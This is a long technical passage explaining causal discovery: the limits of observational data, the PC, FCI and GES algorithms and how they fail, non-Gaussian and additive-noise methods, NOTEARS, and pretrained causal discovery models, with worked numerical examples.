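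"Almost all" here means all except a set of measure zero. The measured variables have finitely many values, so a finite list of probabilities is enough to answer every question about a model, and we can treat that list as a point in a space. A set of measure zero has no volume in that space, just as a line has no area in a square. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being in such a set.

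In some models, such as one where X is a coin toss and Y := X, experiments determine all the counterfactuals. But observational data alone never determine all the effects of interventions, which matter most for decisions. For every model, there is another model with the same observational distribution but different interventional distributions. If the variables are related at all, this other model can have one hidden cause that produces all of them, with no arrows between them. The hidden-cause model of X and Y above is an example.

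When two variables are unrelated, a rival model in which one affects the other can still fit the data. Suppose half of all patients get a treatment that has no effect, and half of all patients recover, treated or untreated. In Bareinboim and colleagues' rival model, half of the patients always recover, and half of these get the treatment. A quarter never recover, and all of them get it. The last quarter would recover only with treatment, and none of them get it. Recovery is 50% in both the treated and the untreated group, so the data show no association. Yet treating everyone would raise recovery to 75%, while treating no one would leave it at 50%.

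Even unlimited observational data would not show which of the rival models is correct. More records reduce sampling error, bringing our estimate closer to the exact joint distribution of the measured variables. But the theorem already assumes that we know this distribution, and the rival models all share it.

Assumptions can rule out these rival models. Bareinboim and colleagues quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto "no causes in, no causes out", and stress that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible. In the hospital example, the causal graph and causal sufficiency together excluded every model with a different treatment effect. The theorem also does not measure how far the rivals are from the truth. It guarantees that at least one interventional question cannot be answered from observational data alone, but a decision may not depend on that question.

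### The dispute over language

Pearl has long argued that causal questions need a language beyond probability. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers impossible for systems that learn only associations. In the same year, he and Dana Mackenzie published the popular book *The Book of Why*. In a review of the book, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2019) objected that scientists could answer causal questions well before Pearl's methods, and that Pearl complicates statistical problems by wrapping them in a causal structure. Pearl replied in the comments that nobody can answer such questions without "snapping out of statistical vocabulary". He challenged readers to solve one toy problem from start to finish, such as whether to use the totals or the separate groups in Simpson's paradox.

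Mlodozeniec and colleagues do this for their aspirin example. Let z be how bad a headache is at the start, t the dose and y how long the headache lasts. Stars mark the same quantities for someone whose dose another person assigns, D is a survey of people who chose their own doses, and θ stands for the unknown parameters. Their joint model of both worlds is

p(z\*, t\*, y\*, θ, D) = p(z\* | θ) q(t\*) p(y\* | z\*, t\*, θ) × p(D | θ) p(θ)

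The survey gives information about θ, which in turn gives information about y\*. With the parameters they use for their illustration, people who choose double the dose have headaches that last about 55% longer, but assigning someone double the dose halves the expected duration. This result depends on three assumptions about the second world, which have counterparts in Pearl's notation:

| Assumption | With the do-operator | In the joint model, with q for the second world |
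|---|---|---|
| The assigned dose ignores severity | delete the arrow from z to t | q(t given z) = q(t) |
| Assigning a dose leaves initial severity as it was | P(z given do(t)) = P(z) | q(z) = p(z) |
| The headache mechanism stays the same | P(y given z, do(t)) = P(y given z, t) | q(y given z, t) = p(y given z, t) |

The survey cannot test the last two rows, but they determine the predicted effect of setting X. Given the correlation of 0.6, someone who writes q(y | x) = p(y | x) concludes that setting X to 1 moves the mean of Y to 0.6, while someone who writes q(y) = p(y) concludes that it has no effect on Y. Both joint models are valid and fit the data perfectly.

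Choosing the right equations also takes causal knowledge. Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn that if z included a blood measurement taken after the aspirin, and the aspirin worked by changing it, then q(z) = p(z) would block the drug's main effect. The modeller can avoid this mistake only by knowing that the arrow runs from the dose to the measurement. They call Markov equivalence a non-issue in their approach because the modeller states how the two worlds are related. Stating the relationship makes the assumption easier to see, but the modeller still has to get it right.

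In the model with X := H, the probability of the data is the same for every value of the unknown effect b. A Bayesian can still put a prior on b and compute a posterior, but the posterior will be identical to the prior, however large the sample.

The disagreement is mostly about what "probability" means. The hierarchy theorem supports Pearl if it means the joint distribution of the measured variables in one setting, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues are right that probability is enough if it includes joint models of several settings. Gelman himself writes that he does not think statistical techniques can identify causal effects without causal structure or assumptions. The do-operator saves more writing as the number of variables grows. Ten yes-or-no variables have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible settings, since one can leave each variable alone, set it to yes or set it to no. A single causal graph specifies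 what stays fixed across all of these settings.

Gelman thinks do(x) is clear for a treatment but not for something like body weight, because people can lose weight in different ways and some of those ways are healthier than others. One commenter suggested adding diet and exercise to the graph and intervening on those. Pearl rejected the idea that causes must be things we can manipulate. Gelman's point seems right for a system that has to act, because the system can recommend a diet or a drug but cannot directly set a person's weight.

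He also doubts that researchers can discover causal graphs from patterns of independence, because in the problems he has worked on, everything is connected to everything else. In a field where that is true, the causal graph joins every pair of variables and, like the hospital's, implies no independences. With ten variables, 3,628,800 such graphs would fit the data equally well, one for each possible causal order.

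## Learning graphs from independence tests

Causal discovery means estimating a causal graph, or part of one, from data. An algorithm can test the data for independences and find the graphs that imply them. The best-known algorithm of this kind is PC, named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991.

### The PC algorithm on four variables

Suppose an employment office invites people to a training course by e-mail (A) and by text message (B), tossing a separate coin for each invitation. Both invitations make people more likely to attend (C), and attending affects their later earnings (D). The graph is A → C ← B, plus C → D. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (Huber, 2024) uses this example, and *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) runs PC on a graph of the same shape. PC receives only the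 data on the four variables, not their order in time.

1. Join every pair of variables with a plain line, which makes six lines.
2. Test each pair for independence. Only A and B are independent, so remove the line between them and record that this took no conditioning.
3. Test the remaining pairs again, conditioning on one neighbour at a time. Among people with the same attendance, the e-mail carries no information about earnings, so remove the line A – D and record C as the variable that separated them. The line B – D goes for the same reason.
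4. Condition on two neighbours at a time. The pairs A – C, B – C and C – D stay dependent, so their lines remain.
5. Look for colliders. A and B are both joined to C but not to each other, and they were independent without conditioning on C. Only a collider fits this, so the arrows are A → C ← B.
6. Direct what is left. An arrow from D to C would create another collider, A → C ← D, and A and D would then have been independent without conditioning on C. They were not, so the arrow is C → D.

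PC has now recovered the whole graph, including the arrow that matters for deciding whether to offer the course.

Without the text messages, the graph is the chain A → C → D. PC again removes the line A – D after conditioning on C, which shows that C is not a collider. Both chains and the fork fit that result, so PC leaves A – C – D as plain lines, which don't show whether attendance affects earnings or the reverse. Including the text messages, a second and independent cause of attendance, let PC direct the arrow from attendance to earnings.

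In general, the output has an arrow wherever all the graphs in the Markov equivalence class agree on an edge's direction, and a plain line wherever they differ. Researchers call this output a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG).

PC is also much faster than checking every graph. Ten variables have 45 pairs, and each pair has 2⁸ = 256 possible conditioning sets, so there are at most 11,520 tests. PC runs fewer because it conditions only on neighbours. Glymour and colleagues write that it can handle tens of thousands of variables if the graph is sparse and the tests are simple. Sparsity matters because the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has.

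### What the guarantee assumes

With unlimited independent records from one distribution, PC finds the true equivalence class under four conditions:

- The Markov condition: every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Any two variables without an arrow between them then have some set that separates them, so PC can remove their line.
- Faithfulness: every independence in the data comes from the graph, and none from effects that cancel. PC then never removes a line that belongs in the graph.
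- Causal sufficiency: no common cause is hidden, so a line that survives all the tests represents an arrow.
- Correct tests: each test gives the answer that unlimited data would give.

Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* that observational data cannot in general verify faithfulness or causal sufficiency. Someone who acts on PC's output therefore relies on outside knowledge for both.

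### Hidden common causes

The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm does not assume causal sufficiency. Suppose the true graph is X → Y ← H → Z ← W and H was not recorded. Independence tests leave the lines X – Y – Z – W. X and Z are independent without conditioning on Y, so Y must be a collider, and the line Y – Z needs an arrowhead at Y. Y and W are independent without conditioning on Z, so the Z end of that line also needs an arrowhead. FCI draws the line as Y ↔ Z to indicate a hidden common cause, which PC cannot do.

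FCI starts by removing lines as PC does. With hidden causes, however, the set that separates two variables may include variables that are neighbours of neither, so FCI makes a second round of tests with a wider choice of conditioning sets. It then places a mark on each end of each line. If the records are not a selected sample, the marks have these meanings:

| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or through other variables |
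| A ↔ B | neither causes the other, and they share a hidden common cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A may cause B, or they may share a hidden cause, or both |
| A o–o B | the tests determine neither end |

For the training course, FCI's output is A o→ C ←o B and C → D. The circles remain because the tests alone cannot show that the e-mail causes attendance. The coin tosses do show it, but FCI does not use that information. Under faithfulness, the arrow C → D rules out a hidden H that affects both attendance and earnings. Such an H would make C a collider on the path A → C ← H → D, so conditioning on attendance would make the e-mail and earnings dependent, but they were independent. The plain difference in earnings between people who did and did not attend is therefore the effect of the course. In a real programme, motivated people would probably both attend more and earn more. FCI would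 then keep a line between A and D, and this conclusion would not follow.

The extra tests can make FCI very slow. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes RFCI, a faster variant that skips the second round of tests but loses some of the information FCI can provide.

### Scoring graphs instead of testing pairs

Greedy Equivalence Search, GES, which David Chickering introduced in 2002, gets to the same class as PC by comparing scores. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, which *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) writes as

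score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters) − (d/2) log N

where d is the number of free parameters and N the number of records. Each extra arrow improves the fit a little, even if it is spurious, and the second term is the price of adding it.

GES starts with no arrows. It repeatedly makes the single addition that raises the score most, until no addition helps, and then makes deletions in the same way. In the training example, it might join the e-mail to earnings early because the two are correlated. Once attendance is in the graph, that arrow adds almost nothing to the fit, so deleting it raises the score by removing its penalty. Each step moves between whole equivalence classes, so GES never has to choose between graphs that fit equally well. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) states that GES returns the true class if the score is locally consistent.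 A score is locally consistent if, with enough data, adding an arrow raises it when the two variables are dependent given the existing parents of the variable the arrow points to, and lowers it when they are independent given those parents.

So each comparison of scores is in effect an independence test. In a linear model with normal noise, an extra arrow raises the first term by −(N/2) log(1 − r²), where r is the partial correlation, the correlation left between two variables after regressing both on the conditioning variables. The arrow improves the score if −N log(1 − r²) is greater than log N. With 1,000 records this requires |r| above about 0.083, and with 100 records above about 0.21. Like PC, GES can miss a weak dependence, and *From Guess2Graph* (2025) points out that early mistakes in GES also affect later steps. The standard form of GES also assumes causal sufficiency, although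 *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* (2025) extends the approach to some linear models with hidden variables.

### Effects that cancel

Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, give a small model that violates faithfulness. We can think of X as the carbohydrate in a meal, Z as the insulin a patient injects for it and Y as her blood sugar afterwards, each measured from its average:

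- X := U₁
- Z := X + U₂
- Y := 2X − 2Z + U₃

The U terms are independent standard normal noise. An extra unit of carbohydrate (X) raises blood sugar (Y) by 2 directly and lowers it by 2 through the extra insulin (Z). Substituting for Z gives Y = −2U₂ + U₃, so X and Y are independent. PC removes the line between them without conditioning on Z, and therefore draws X → Z ← Y. According to this graph, injecting more insulin would not change blood sugar, whereas in the model each unit lowers it by 2. More data would not correct the graph, because it is consistent with the result of every test PC runs.

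People usually defend faithfulness on the grounds that exact cancellation has measure zero, as Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes describe in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012). This is less reassuring when something regulates the outcome, as a patient with diabetes regulates blood sugar or a thermostat regulates temperature, because the aim of regulation is to make the effects cancel.

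Jonnalagedda and colleagues point out that exact formulas, such as those in company accounts, cause a different violation. Suppose a firm's tax bill is always 20% of its profit, and paying it reduces the firm's cash. Among firms with the same profit, the tax bill never varies, so it is independent of cash given profit. PC would remove the line between tax and cash even though tax affects cash.

### Near-cancellation

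A correlation estimated from n records is typically off by about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 records, so a true correlation much smaller than this is hard to distinguish from zero. Effects that nearly cancel can therefore cause errors in PC as serious as those caused by effects that cancel exactly. Zhang and Spirtes proposed a stronger condition for jointly normal variables, λ-strong-faithfulness, which requires every partial correlation to be larger than λ in absolute value unless the graph implies that it is zero.

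The measure-zero defence does not cover this condition. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, calculated how much of the space of linear models violates it, with noise of variance 1 and every coefficient equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. For three families of graphs on p variables, they proved that the share is at least 1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ, where m depends on the graph:

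- In a tree, where every variable except the first has one parent, m = p − 1.
- In a ring, where the lines form a single loop if we ignore their direction, m = p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2.
- If one variable affects another through all the remaining variables in parallel, m = (p − 2)(2ᵖ⁻³ + 1).

With λ = 0.01, roughly the sampling error for 10,000 records, the formulas give these minimum shares:

| Graph | 5 variables | 10 variables | 20 variables |
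|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| Ring | 10% | 37% | 85% |
| Parallel paths | 14% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Uhler and colleagues also simulated random graphs. In graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, nearly all the models violated the condition at λ = 0.1, about 90% at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. A λ of 0.001 corresponds to about a million records. Excluding weak effects by keeping every coefficient away from zero greatly reduced violations in trees, where only one path joins any two variables. It made hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel paths, because strong effects can also cancel each other.

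These percentages count models in which at least one partial correlation is too small, so they are not failure rates for PC. PC may never test that correlation, or may get most of the graph right anyway. Nobody knows how real coefficients are distributed, and the share of violations would be lower if more of them were near −1 or 1. But when Uhler and colleagues counted only the correlations between neighbours in the graph, given conditioning sets of the size PC uses, the share fell only slightly. Their result means that PC's guarantee for unlimited data gives little assurance at any particular sample size.

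### Why conditional independence is hard to test

The fourth condition, correct tests, is harder to meet when the conditioning variable is continuous. If severity takes two values, we can test whether treatment and survival are independent within the severe cases and within the mild ones. If severity is continuous, hardly any two records share a value, so the test has to assume something about how treatment and survival vary with severity.

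Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test of conditional independence is reliable for all continuous distributions. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the variables are conditionally independent, it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

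Their proof encodes X in the last digits of Z. Suppose X and Y are dependent given Z, and one record has Z = 0.528316 and X = 0.71. Appending the digits of X to Z changes Z to 0.52831671. Doing this in every record hardly changes the data, but the new Z contains X to two decimal places, so knowing X as well adds nothing about Y, apart from a rounding error that the full proof removes. X and Y are now independent given Z, but a test that detected the original dependence would almost always wrongly reject independence here too.

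A useful test of conditional independence must rule out some distributions in advance. Fisher's z, the most common test, assumes joint normality. To test whether X and Y are independent given Z, Shah and Peters propose regressing X on Z and Y on Z, by any method, and checking whether the two sets of errors are correlated. Their test controls false alarms in large samples if both regressions predict well enough, which is easier to judge than an assumption about the whole joint distribution. It misses dependences that leave the errors uncorrelated on average.

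Even with a suitable test, the chance of detecting a dependence falls as the conditioning set grows. Ten yes-or-no variables split the records into 1,024 groups, so 2,000 patients would average about two per group. When the test fails to detect a dependence, PC treats the variables as independent and removes the line between them, so small samples tend to produce graphs with too few arrows. Huber notes that using a stricter threshold to account for the large number of tests reduces false alarms but makes real effects harder to detect.

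### How one wrong test spreads

Averin and colleagues explain that a false alarm in an independence test leaves an extra line in the graph. A missed dependence removes a real line and can also make PC record the wrong separating set, which it later uses to find colliders.

In another model from Faltenbacher and colleagues, X → Y → Z, both effects are 0.2 and the noise terms have variance 1. The correlation between X and Z is only 0.04. With 1,000 records, a test at the 5% level will almost always detect the two direct links but will miss the link between X and Z about three times in four. When the test misses that link, PC removes the line X – Z without conditioning on Y, so it makes Y a collider and draws X → Y ← Z. The correct output is X – Y – Z, with no arrowheads. Because PC has reversed the arrow between Y and Z, a decision-maker would wrongly conclude that changing Y has no effect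 on Z.

Errors can also spread through the graph. Once PC has found a collider, it directs the neighbouring lines so that they don't create others, and those arrows determine the direction of further lines. Faltenbacher and colleagues describe a long row of variables with a collider near each end. The first collider forces all the arrows between them to point right, while the second forces them to point left. A careful program will flag this contradiction, but if the first collider was a mistake, it will also have produced wrong arrows on its other side that the program doesn't flag.

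The same fragility appears in real data. In a dataset on 392 cars, fuel economy and engine displacement tested as independent given weight and horsepower, and also given weight and acceleration. PC marks horsepower as a collider only if it happens to use the second set. A variant called PC-stable reduces this dependence on the order of the variables by removing lines only after it has finished all the tests that condition on the same number of variables.

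Faltenbacher and colleagues propose reporting the share of PC's tests that agree with its final graph. For the cars it was 0.917, so about one test in twelve contradicted the graph, although the usual output showed no conflict. A low share means that an assumption or a test has failed, but the graph can be wrong even when the share is 1, as it is for the insulin model.

### Possible remedies

One response is to draw fewer arrows, as a variant called conservative PC does. It tests every set of neighbours that might separate a pair of variables. In the chain with effects of 0.2, it would usually find X and Z independent both with and without conditioning on Y, and so would leave the directions open. It needs a weaker form of faithfulness, in which variables joined by an arrow stay dependent whatever we condition on. The insulin model violates even this condition, since carbohydrate affects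 blood sugar directly. Uhler and colleagues found only slightly fewer violations of the weaker condition.

Another approach is to combine evidence. Some methods pool several kinds of independence test, but Averin and colleagues judge that each such addition usually fixes only one weakness and does not solve the problem of large conditioning sets. Antti Hyttinen and colleagues instead ran every possible test and searched for the graph that contradicted the results least. This is more accurate but very slow. Faltenbacher and colleagues report that it took up to half an hour for seven variables and often several hours for eight.

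Experts can also require or forbid particular arrows. If they are unsure, *From Guess2Graph* suggests using their guesses only to decide which tests to run first, so that the data still determine which lines to remove.

Knowing the order in time helps most. Uhler and colleagues point out that faithfulness is then unnecessary, because we can test each variable against each earlier one, conditioning on all the other earlier variables. In the insulin model, the meal comes first, then the injection, then the blood sugar reading. Carbohydrate and blood sugar are dependent given insulin, so the test finds the direct effect that PC missed. The other two tests find the remaining arrows. This works even if every variable affects every later one, where PC cannot direct any arrow. But the conditioning sets are large. With 20 variables, each test on the last one conditions on 18 others. Time order also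 does not rule out hidden common causes. For example, an unrecorded illness can lead first to a prescription and later to a death.

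## Learning direction from the form of the mechanisms

Beretta's result shows that the joint distribution of two variables does not by itself determine which one is the cause. Stronger assumptions about the mechanisms can make it possible to tell. If causes act only in a restricted way, such as linearly, a model of that kind may fit the data in one direction but not the other.

### Straight lines and uniform noise

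Suppose a train leaves up to a minute early or late, then gains or loses up to a minute on the way. Let X be its departure delay and Y its arrival delay, both in minutes. The mechanism is Y := X + N, where X and N are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. An algorithm receives two columns of numbers, with no label showing which event came first.

A least-squares regression of Y on X has a slope of 1. The residual, the part of Y that the regression does not predict, is N. It is independent of X because the train's gains and losses on the way don't depend on when it left.

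Now regress X on Y. X and N each have variance 1/3, so Y has variance 2/3, its covariance with X is 1/3, and the slope is 1/2. The residual is X − Y/2 = (X − N)/2. It is uncorrelated with Y, as least-squares residuals always are, but its range depends on Y:

| Arrival Y | Range of the residual |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 only |

A train that arrives 2 minutes late must have left a minute late and lost another minute on the way. One that arrives on time could have left anywhere from a minute early to a minute late. The spread of possible departure times therefore depends on the arrival time, so a straight line with independent noise fits only when predicting arrival from departure. To detect this, an algorithm has to test for any kind of dependence between the residuals and the predictor, because their correlation is zero in both directions.

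The method fails with normal variables. If X and N are normal with equal variances, (X − N)/2 and X + N are still uncorrelated. Because they are also jointly normal, they are independent, so the reverse model fits perfectly. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, explains the general case with the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, every variable that appears in both sums is normal. In the reverse regression, X and N appear in both Y and the residual, so a linear model of two variables is reversible only if the cause and the noise are both normal.

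In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues extended this result to any number of variables with LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. If all the mechanisms are linear, and the noise terms are independent and none of them is normal (Gaussian), the joint distribution determines the whole causal graph. *DirectLiNGAM* (2011) finds the graph by repeating the train calculation. It regresses the other variables on each variable in turn. A variable that is independent of all the resulting residuals goes first in the causal order. The method then subtracts that variable's effect from the others and repeats the search to find the next one.

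LiNGAM does not need faithfulness. In the insulin model, PC went wrong because the two effects of carbohydrate on blood sugar cancelled. If the noise in that model were uniform, DirectLiNGAM would put carbohydrate first and insulin second, and a regression of blood sugar on both would give the correct effects of 2 and −2. But Ni warns that noise close to normal carries little information about direction in a finite sample.

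### Curved relationships

An additive-noise model has the form Y := f(X) + N, with N independent of X. A curved f can make the causal direction identifiable even when the noise is normal. For example, let X be how far the outdoor temperature is above or below a comfortable level, with mean 0 and a symmetric distribution, and let electricity use be Y := X² + N. Heating and air conditioning both use power, so hot and cold days are equally common at every level of use. The best prediction of X from Y is therefore 0, and the residual is X itself. This residual tends to be farther from 0 when use is high, so it depends on Y and the reverse model fails.

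Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, set out when this works. If X and N are both normal, only a straight line is reversible. Without that restriction, and under some smoothness conditions, every reversible model falls into one of five classes that Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen identified in 2009:

- The function is linear, and the cause and the noise are normal.
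- The function is linear, and the cause and the noise each have a log density of the form c₁exp(c₂x) + c₃x + c₄.
- In the other three classes the function always rises or always falls and flattens out at one end, and the cause and the noise come from particular families, most of them with exponential tails.

*Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second class. Let Y := −X + N, where X and N both follow the Gumbel distribution, whose log density is −x − exp(−x). The same joint distribution results if Y is the cause and X := log(1 + exp(−Y)) + M, with M independent of Y. LiNGAM would infer X → Y from these data. If the nonlinear model were true, LiNGAM would be wrong, and its residuals would not reveal the error.

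Such coincidences are rare in one sense. Peters and colleagues show that for a given function and noise distribution, the distributions of the cause that make the model reversible all lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of possible distributions is infinite-dimensional. But as with faithfulness, a near-coincidence is enough to make the direction hard to identify from a finite sample. For example, a model with a slightly curved function and normal noise is almost reversible.

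For more than two variables, Peters and colleagues propose the algorithm RESIT, which finds the causal order starting from the last variable. The last variable affects none of the others, so its noise is independent of all of them. RESIT regresses each variable on all the rest, places the one whose residual depends least on the others last, removes it and repeats. It then deletes unnecessary arrows. An early mistake affects every later step, and detecting dependence on many variables at once requires very large samples.

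Researchers have relaxed the assumption in several ways, such as letting the size of the noise vary with the cause. Montagna and Locatello (2026) note in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that identifying a graph from purely observational data still requires additive noise or some variation of it. These relaxations don't help with the hospital's records, because severity, treatment and survival each take only two values. Ni points out that some of these restrictions stop being informative for such variables.

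The data can refute the assumption of additive noise. If the residuals are dependent in both directions, either the assumption is false or the regression fits badly. If they are independent in exactly one direction, the inferred causal direction still depends on the assumption, and the Gumbel example shows that the data cannot confirm it.

### Hidden causes and changes of scale

Suppose H, U₁ and U₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and H is hidden. Let X := H + U₁ and Y := H + U₂, so neither variable affects the other. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1/2 and a residual of H/2 + U₂ − U₁/2. X and this residual both contain H and U₁, which are not normal, so they are dependent by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. The same is true when X is regressed on Y. *Estimation of causal orders in a linear non-Gaussian acyclic model* (2012) uses a general version of this result in a method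 for finding causal orders that is robust to hidden common causes. An algorithm that can reject both directions will draw no arrow here, but one that always chooses the direction with the less dependent residual will draw an arrow in a random direction. If all the variables were normal, the residual would be independent of the regressor in both directions, and the data would not reveal the hidden cause.

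Hidden common causes generally disturb the nonlinear test in the same way. The nonlinear test can also fail when a variable between cause and effect is unrecorded, which is harmless in a linear model. For example, if M := X + U₁ and Y := M² + U₂, both mechanisms have additive noise. If M is unrecorded, substituting for it gives Y = X² + 2XU₁ + U₁² + U₂, where the noise is no longer additive because the term 2XU₁ makes the spread of Y change with X.

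A nonlinear change of scale can affect whether residuals are independent, but a change of units, such as from minutes to seconds, does not. If luck multiplies a person's wage, the noise is additive for the logarithm of the wage but not for the wage in pounds. Post-nonlinear models, Y := g(f(X) + N), allow for an unknown invertible distortion g, but these models are harder to fit, according to Peters and colleagues.

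Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann proved in 2014 that a linear graph can be identified even if all the noise is normal, as long as every noise term has the same variance. In a two-variable model, the effect then has a larger variance than its cause, because it contains the cause's contribution as well as its own noise. For the train, the variances are 1/3 for departure and 2/3 for arrival. But the equal-variance assumption depends on the units. If someone records departures in seconds, their variance becomes 1,200 and the order reverses.

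### Structure learning as continuous optimisation

In 2018 Xun Zheng and colleagues introduced NOTEARS, which replaces the slow search over graphs with an optimisation over ordinary numbers. Let W be a matrix whose entry Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j, with 0 for no arrow. For ten variables, W has 90 entries to choose. With the n records as the rows of a table X, NOTEARS solves

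minimise (1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ Σ |Wᵢⱼ|, subject to h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

The first term measures how badly each variable's parents predict it, and the second penalises arrows. The constraint rules out cycles. Here d is the number of variables, W∘W is W with every entry squared, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

To see why the constraint works, write A for W∘W and expand the exponential:

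exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

The trace of the identity matrix I is d, which the formula subtracts. Each diagonal entry of Aᵏ is a sum over all the routes of k arrows that lead from a variable back to itself, with each route counted as the product of the squared strengths of its arrows. These products are never negative, so routes cannot cancel out. If the graph has a cycle, at least one term is positive and h(W) is greater than 0. If it has no cycle, no route returns to its start, so every remaining term is 0 and h(W) is 0.

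With two variables, let a be the weight of X → Y and b the weight of Y → X. Then h(W) = a²b² + a⁴b⁴/12 + …, which is 0 only if at least one arrow is missing. Since h changes smoothly with a and b, a program can start with both arrows and gradually raise the penalty on h until one of them has a weight close to 0. It then deletes arrows with very small weights. The problem is not convex, so the program may not find the best graph. Ni adds that the numerical tolerance and the cut-off for small weights affect whether the final graph is exactly acyclic.

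The constraint makes no difference to what the data can identify. That depends on the first term, which rewards small squared errors. A variable with no parents contributes its whole variance to the error, and one with parents contributes only the variance of its residual. Leaving out the penalty on arrows, the average squared errors for the train are:

| Units | Departure → arrival | Arrival → departure |
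|---|---|---|
| Both in minutes | 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83 |
| Departure in seconds, arrival in minutes | 1,200 + 1/3 = 1,200.33 | 2/3 + 600 = 600.67 |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 | 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 |

For any pair with correlation r, the error for Y → X minus the error for X → Y is r² times (variance of Y − variance of X). The fit therefore favors an arrow from the less variable quantity to the more variable one. That direction is correct if the noise variances are equal in the units of the data, a condition that simulated data can meet, or nearly meet, because of how they are generated. Rescaling both variables to the same variance removes the preference, so *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) leaves the linear version of NOTEARS out of a test on pairs rescaled this way.

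Later methods combine smooth acyclicity constraints with other models or measures of fit. Some use neural networks for the mechanisms. Ni describes MARCEDES, a 2026 method whose measure of fit can use non-normal noise, as LiNGAM does.

### Pretrained models

All the methods so far start afresh with each dataset. A pretrained causal discovery model instead learns from many simulated datasets with known graphs, and can then estimate the graph for a new dataset in a single pass. Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022), in *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, introduced an early one, AVICI. Its training repeats these steps:

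1. The simulator draws a random graph G, then random mechanisms and noise, and generates a dataset D.
2. The neural network receives D and outputs a probability for every possible arrow.
3. The training program adjusts the network to raise the log probability that it gave to the true graph G.

AVICI takes a table with one row per record and one column per variable, which can also mark values that an experimenter set. Its network alternates between comparing columns and comparing rows. By design, shuffling the records has no effect, and reordering the variables only reorders the output. AVICI gives each arrow a separate probability, so it cannot exclude cycles, although training discourages them. It also assumes causal sufficiency.

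FoundCause, which Blöbaum and colleagues built at Amazon Web Services, is a much larger model of this type, with about 139 million parameters. Each of its 300 rounds of training used about 15,200 simulated datasets, most of them new, each with 2 to 50 observed variables and 100 to 599 records. The simulator varies the shape of the graph, the mechanisms and the noise, hides some variables, and adds faults such as missing values and rounding. The network receives the raw table and 45 statistics for each pair of variables, including correlations and measures of how the two regressions differ. It outputs one table of probabilities for arrows and another for hidden common causes. One of the 45 statistics depends on the units of measurement, so recording a variable in seconds instead of minutes can change the result.

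Other models from 2026 make different choices. *Arrow* (2026) always outputs an acyclic graph. *TabCausal* (2026) can use experimental data alongside observational data. *CDFM* (Qiao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) marks hidden common causes in the same table as the arrows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *CausalArena* that such models are difficult to compare because their training simulators may overlap with the ones used to test them.

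### Assumptions in the simulator

Users of a pretrained model do not have to choose between linear and curved mechanisms or specify anything about the noise. But experiments by Montagna and colleagues count against the hope, which they quote from 2015, that learning from examples would greatly reduce the need to work out conditions for identifiability. They tested CSIvA, another early pretrained model, on the Gumbel example, where a linear model and a curved model in the opposite direction produce the same data. A network trained only on data labelled with the linear model's direction gave that direction, and one trained only on the curved model gave the opposite. A network trained on equal numbers of both did no better than chance. On linear data with normal noise, no network did better than chance.

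Probability theory predicts this. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a simulator is a prior over structural causal models and therefore implies a prior over graphs. The normal variables from the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.6, fit X → Y, Y → X or a hidden common cause equally well. If 40% of the simulated datasets with this distribution come from the first graph, 40% from the second and 20% from the third, a perfectly trained network will give those percentages whether it receives a hundred records or a million.

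Broader training does help with unfamiliar data. When Montagna and colleagues trained CSIvA on one kind of mechanism and tested it on another, it got about half the directions wrong, but training on a mixture cut the errors to about a fifth on linear and curved data. They argue that overlaps like the Gumbel example are rare as long as the noise is additive, with or without a distortion afterwards. But broader training helps only up to a point. Qiao and colleagues prove that their approach finds the true graph, given unlimited data and ideal training, if no other graph and mechanism in the training space can produce the same distribution. A simulator with unrestricted mechanisms can never meet this condition, and neither can one that includes linear mechanisms with normal noise, as FoundCause's does. When the condition fails, the network's answer depends on how often the simulator produced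 each possible explanation.

Pretraining therefore moves the assumptions into the simulated data. Qiao and colleagues write that such a model's role is not to remove assumptions, and Blöbaum and colleagues say that their approach has the same limits as earlier ones. Moving them can still be worthwhile. Lorch and colleagues trained a version of AVICI on a simulator of gene regulation, which contains knowledge that would be hard to express as a rule about noise. A simulator can also represent an assumption as likely instead of certain.

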